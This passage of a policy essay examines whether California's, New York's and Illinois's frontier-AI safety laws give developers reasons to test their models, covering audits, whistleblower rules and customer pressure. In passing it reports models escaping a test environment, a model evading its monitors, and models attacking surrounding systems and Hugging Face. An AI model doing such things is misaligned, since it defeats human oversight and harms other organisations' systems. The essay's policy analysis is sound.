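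The Midas Project alleges that this breaks California's law. OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It says the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. OpenAI had published Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity under the older framework. But that framework has no category for loss of control, and some of OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

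### Do the state laws make developers find out?

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The small firm with the retrained chemistry model meets neither condition, so it is exempt from them.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, one of which is setting thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing whether its models reach them. The law doesn't specify any test or how thorough an assessment must be. In the EU, by contrast, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it.

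Several of the law's other duties depend on what the developer has already assessed or knows:

- With each new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, and their results.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.
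- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

A developer that assesses its models less has fewer results to publish, and one that keeps poor logs will discover fewer incidents, although its framework must describe how it identifies them. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help someone make nerve agents can truthfully say it has no evidence of this risk. A court might still find that statement unreasonable if the developer deliberately avoided the test.

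Whether a developer has to investigate a danger therefore depends mostly on what its framework promises. Skipping a promised test is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. Suppose the test is a laboratory trial that costs $2 million, and the developer thinks the state has a one-in-four chance of catching it if it skips the trial. The expected penalty is at most $250,000, far less than the cost of the trial. The developer could also amend the framework to drop the trial, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

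California's SB 53 may make vague promises more attractive, because a developer can't easily break one. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments in its framework. The bill was already before the legislature, but the governor hadn't signed it yet, so the law can't be the whole reason for the change.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as generally tracking the other two. Illinois, too, requires developers to summarise the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. They must report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it, according to the technology distributor Carahsoft. New York also sets a 72-hour limit. A shorter deadline gets known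 incidents to officials sooner, but it doesn't give developers a reason to look for more of them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the California approach as a way to generate evidence while regulators still know little. Because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own practices and gives the state power to check their claims. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and California still has to build its capacity to evaluate and verify. Other governments are in a similar position. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in testing and verification.

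### Audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois goes further by requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, according to Wilson Sonsini, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days.

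Law firms describe the scope of these audits differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. Skadden also mentions an assessment of the developer's internal controls, and Crowell & Moring says the audits examine model risks and mitigations. If DLA Piper's narrower reading is right, a developer whose framework promises few tests could pass every year without learning much about its models.

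An audit makes a broken promise harder to hide. If it made detection certain, the expected penalty for skipping the $2 million trial would rise from $250,000 to as much as $1 million. That is still less than the trial costs, but Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for each later violation. Audits could therefore make developers keep expensive promises, but could also make them more reluctant to write such promises down, unless somebody else sets a minimum. Developers also still choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that worked badly for credit ratings.

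### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a missing test long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to let these employees report problems anonymously within the company. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's law has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

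California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. An engineer who trains models and learns that a colleague cancelled a safety test may not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation of SB 53.

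Neither protection helps much when a company skips a test that it never promised in its framework, because skipping it breaks no rule. An employee could instead report a public danger, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and the skipped test might well have provided the evidence for that belief. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful for exposing bad results that a company has hidden than for exposing gaps in its testing.

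### Developers that published bad news

Some developers have measured and disclosed things that did them no obvious good. OpenAI kept testing Astra until it had confirmed the Critical rating. It also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors and that GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked surrounding systems in tests. Anthropic let METR check its report on the pace of its research, and METR criticised the report.

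The theory can explain some of this, because OpenAI was already treating Astra as Critical and further testing might have lowered the burden. But no tier depended on publishing the result about the monitors. To explain why the result was published, we have to add benefits of measurement that the simplest version of the calculation leaves out.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face, although SB 53 did not cover it. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI might have found it hard to keep an attack on another company quiet. But *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed.

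In November OpenAI published detailed test results for a new tool that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that platforms had depended on a handful of such tools, whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish how well their tools worked. Publishing a safety tool's error rate is probably easier for a company than publishing the dangers of its main product, but OpenAI still went first when no rule required it to.

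### Who rewards measurement?

Companies test partly to protect their reputations. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in December 2025. They had no legal duty to answer. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. But ratings have limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened earlier pledges to pause development while the institute was publishing grades.

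Customers can ask for evidence before they buy. A bank that has to explain to an examiner how it controls its mortgage chatbot has good reason to ask the supplier for test results. If the bank won't buy without them, a supplier that hasn't tested its chatbot loses the sale, which may matter more than a $1 million penalty. Pressure from customers works best for harms that they would suffer themselves. A bank cares whether a chatbot quotes the wrong interest rate, but it has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a nerve agent.

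Insurers could have a similar effect if they asked for test results before offering cover, instead of charging every developer the average price.

Government testers can bring knowledge of weapons that a company can't easily hire, and they give the developer a judgement other than its own to cite. OpenAI planned for government agencies to test Astra before wider release. These arrangements are mostly voluntary in the United States, so they benefit developers that are already willing to test and put little pressure on the rest.

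### Conduct and motive

Some developers have released models without reports, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and hardly any company commits to looking for unknown risks. These facts don't show that anyone skipped a test for fear of the result. A developer could also have skipped it because the launch was rushed or because it honestly believed the test was unnecessary.

The details sometimes favour one explanation. OpenAI already had a full set of tests for the ordinary version of GPT-5.4, and running them again on Pro would have required mostly computing time, so expense doesn't explain the omission very well. But OpenAI seems to believe that giving a tested model more time to think doesn't make it a new model, which would explain the omission without assuming that OpenAI feared bad results.

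The missing risk tiers are similar. OpenAI had already published its worst possible rating for cyberattacks, so leaving out that tier hid nothing. Neglect or a different reading of its obligations is therefore a more likely explanation than concealment for the cyberattack tier. OpenAI had published no equivalent rating for loss of control, so an outsider can't tell whether it had an unwelcome assessment, a reassuring one or none.

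An employee's testimony or internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could settle the question of motive in particular cases. A rule change might also help, as the Indian rule on unrated borrowers did. But only a handful of AI developers are large enough for the state laws to cover, so if they test more once the Illinois audits begin in 2028, it will be hard to tell whether the audits were the reason.
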